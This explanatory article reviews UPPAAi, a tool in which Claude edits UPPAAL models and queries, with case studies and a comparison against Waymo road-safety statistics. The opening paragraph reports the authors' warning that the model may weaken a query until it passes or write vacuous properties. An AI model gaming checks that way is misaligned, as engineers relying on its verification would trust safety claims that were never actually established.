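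In October 2026, Dolog and colleagues presented UPPAAi, an extension of UPPAAL that lets a language model create and edit models, run queries and explain the results. They tried it with Anthropic's Claude in seven case studies. They warn that because the language model may write both the UPPAAL model and the properties, it can choose the wrong simplification, write a vacuous property or weaken a query until it passes. The user can inspect and undo every change in the ordinary UPPAAL editor.

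In one case, Dolog and colleagues had repeatedly tried and failed, in spare half-hours, to fix an old lane-change model in which two cars could collide. The model was based on the work that introduced multi-lane spatial logic. Over 12 prompts, Claude used UPPAAL to find two bugs, then explained and corrected them. It also shortened the lanes from 700 to 120 units to make the state space small enough to search. At the user's suggestion, it checked the full model, which had more lanes and cars, only statistically.

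The exhaustive result therefore covers only situations that fit on 120 units of road. If a fast car starts 200 units behind a slow one, for instance, the short model leaves out their encounter. Extending the result to the full road would require a separate argument, such as a proof that every dangerous encounter also occurs on the short road. Simulations of the full model can only bound the probability of a collision, although Dolog and colleagues describe these statistical results as "guarantees".

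### Breaking the model on purpose

To detect vacuous properties, Dolog and colleagues recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken version of the model. Their example is a conveyor belt that should push black boxes off and let red ones pass. The original controller had one timer for all boxes, so when a second black box arrived, it reset the timer and the first box travelled past the pusher. Claude gave each black box its own timer, and the sorting properties then held.

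Claude next broke the model twice, once by going back to a single timer and once by providing four timers for five black boxes. UPPAAL reported violations both times, so the properties could detect missing timers. The study does not explain why red boxes could also end up off the belt in the broken versions.

A broken version shows only that a property can fail, so it doesn't replace other checks. For instance, the braking-car model with the mistyped guard satisfies `A[] (Unseen or React) imply y <= 8` even though the car never brakes. If an engineer tested the query by raising the time limit in React from 3 to 4 units, the response could take 9 units and the query would fail, as it should. But the original model would still contain the mistyped guard, and only a query such as `E<> Brake` would reveal it.

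Properties can also hold for an unhelpful reason. In the stormwater-pond case, a controller that chose at random caused about as few overflows as one that had learned its task, because it kept the pond nearly empty. Its average water level was 0.22 m, compared with 1.32 m for the learned controller.

### Predictions that UPPAAL refuted

UPPAAL's results also corrected Claude's predictions, including the one about the network schedule. Another prediction concerned Fischer's protocol, the resource-sharing protocol from the same study, in which each process must write its number into a shared variable within 2 time units. The model includes this limit in both an invariant and a guard.

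Claude predicted that removing the invariant would let two processes use the resource at once. UPPAAL showed that they still couldn't, because the guard prevented a late write. But without the invariant, a process could wait until the guard no longer allowed it to write, and the model could then deadlock.

UPPAAL can settle such questions because they concern the model, but Dolog and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether the model matches the real system. They note that each case was a single session with one language model, and that their conclusions about quality and productivity are judgements, not measurements. They plan to repeat the sessions and test other language models.

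### Compared with road statistics

Crash statistics from real roads don't depend on a model of the vehicle. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published figures for 271 million miles through June 2026. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company calculated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, it implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026.

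An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

These figures include the effects of wet roads, sensor faults and unpredictable drivers as often as Waymo's cars met them. A model checker covers such events only if someone has modelled them, but it then covers every combination of them, including those too rare to appear in the statistics. If a type of event never happened in 271 million miles, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 1 in 90 million miles. This assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same. The comparison with human drivers also depends on choosing people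 who drive in similar places and conditions.

Neither kind of evidence would necessarily reveal the problem Waymo had on freeways in November 2026. According to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of its cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101 on 5 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after repeated incidents of this kind, and that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. An injury-crash rate includes such an incident only if someone gets hurt.

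A verified model with a fixed road map could also miss a lane closure. In CommonUppRoad, lanes are constants, so `offroad()` returns false when a car drives through a closed lane. If the model also contains no cones or workers, `collide()` returns false, and the property `A[] !collide() && !offroad()` can hold in the model.

An engineer could add lane closures to the model by letting the opponent in a timed game decide which lanes are closed. With the braking and response times of the earlier example, a car at 30 m/s needs 114 m to stop. If its sensors recognise a closure only from 100 m away and it has no free lane to move into, UPPAAL would correctly find no safe strategy. But this covers only the closures the engineer thought to include. Potter also mentions a Waymo car that tried to pass police who were holding back traffic, which the engineer would have to add to the model separately.
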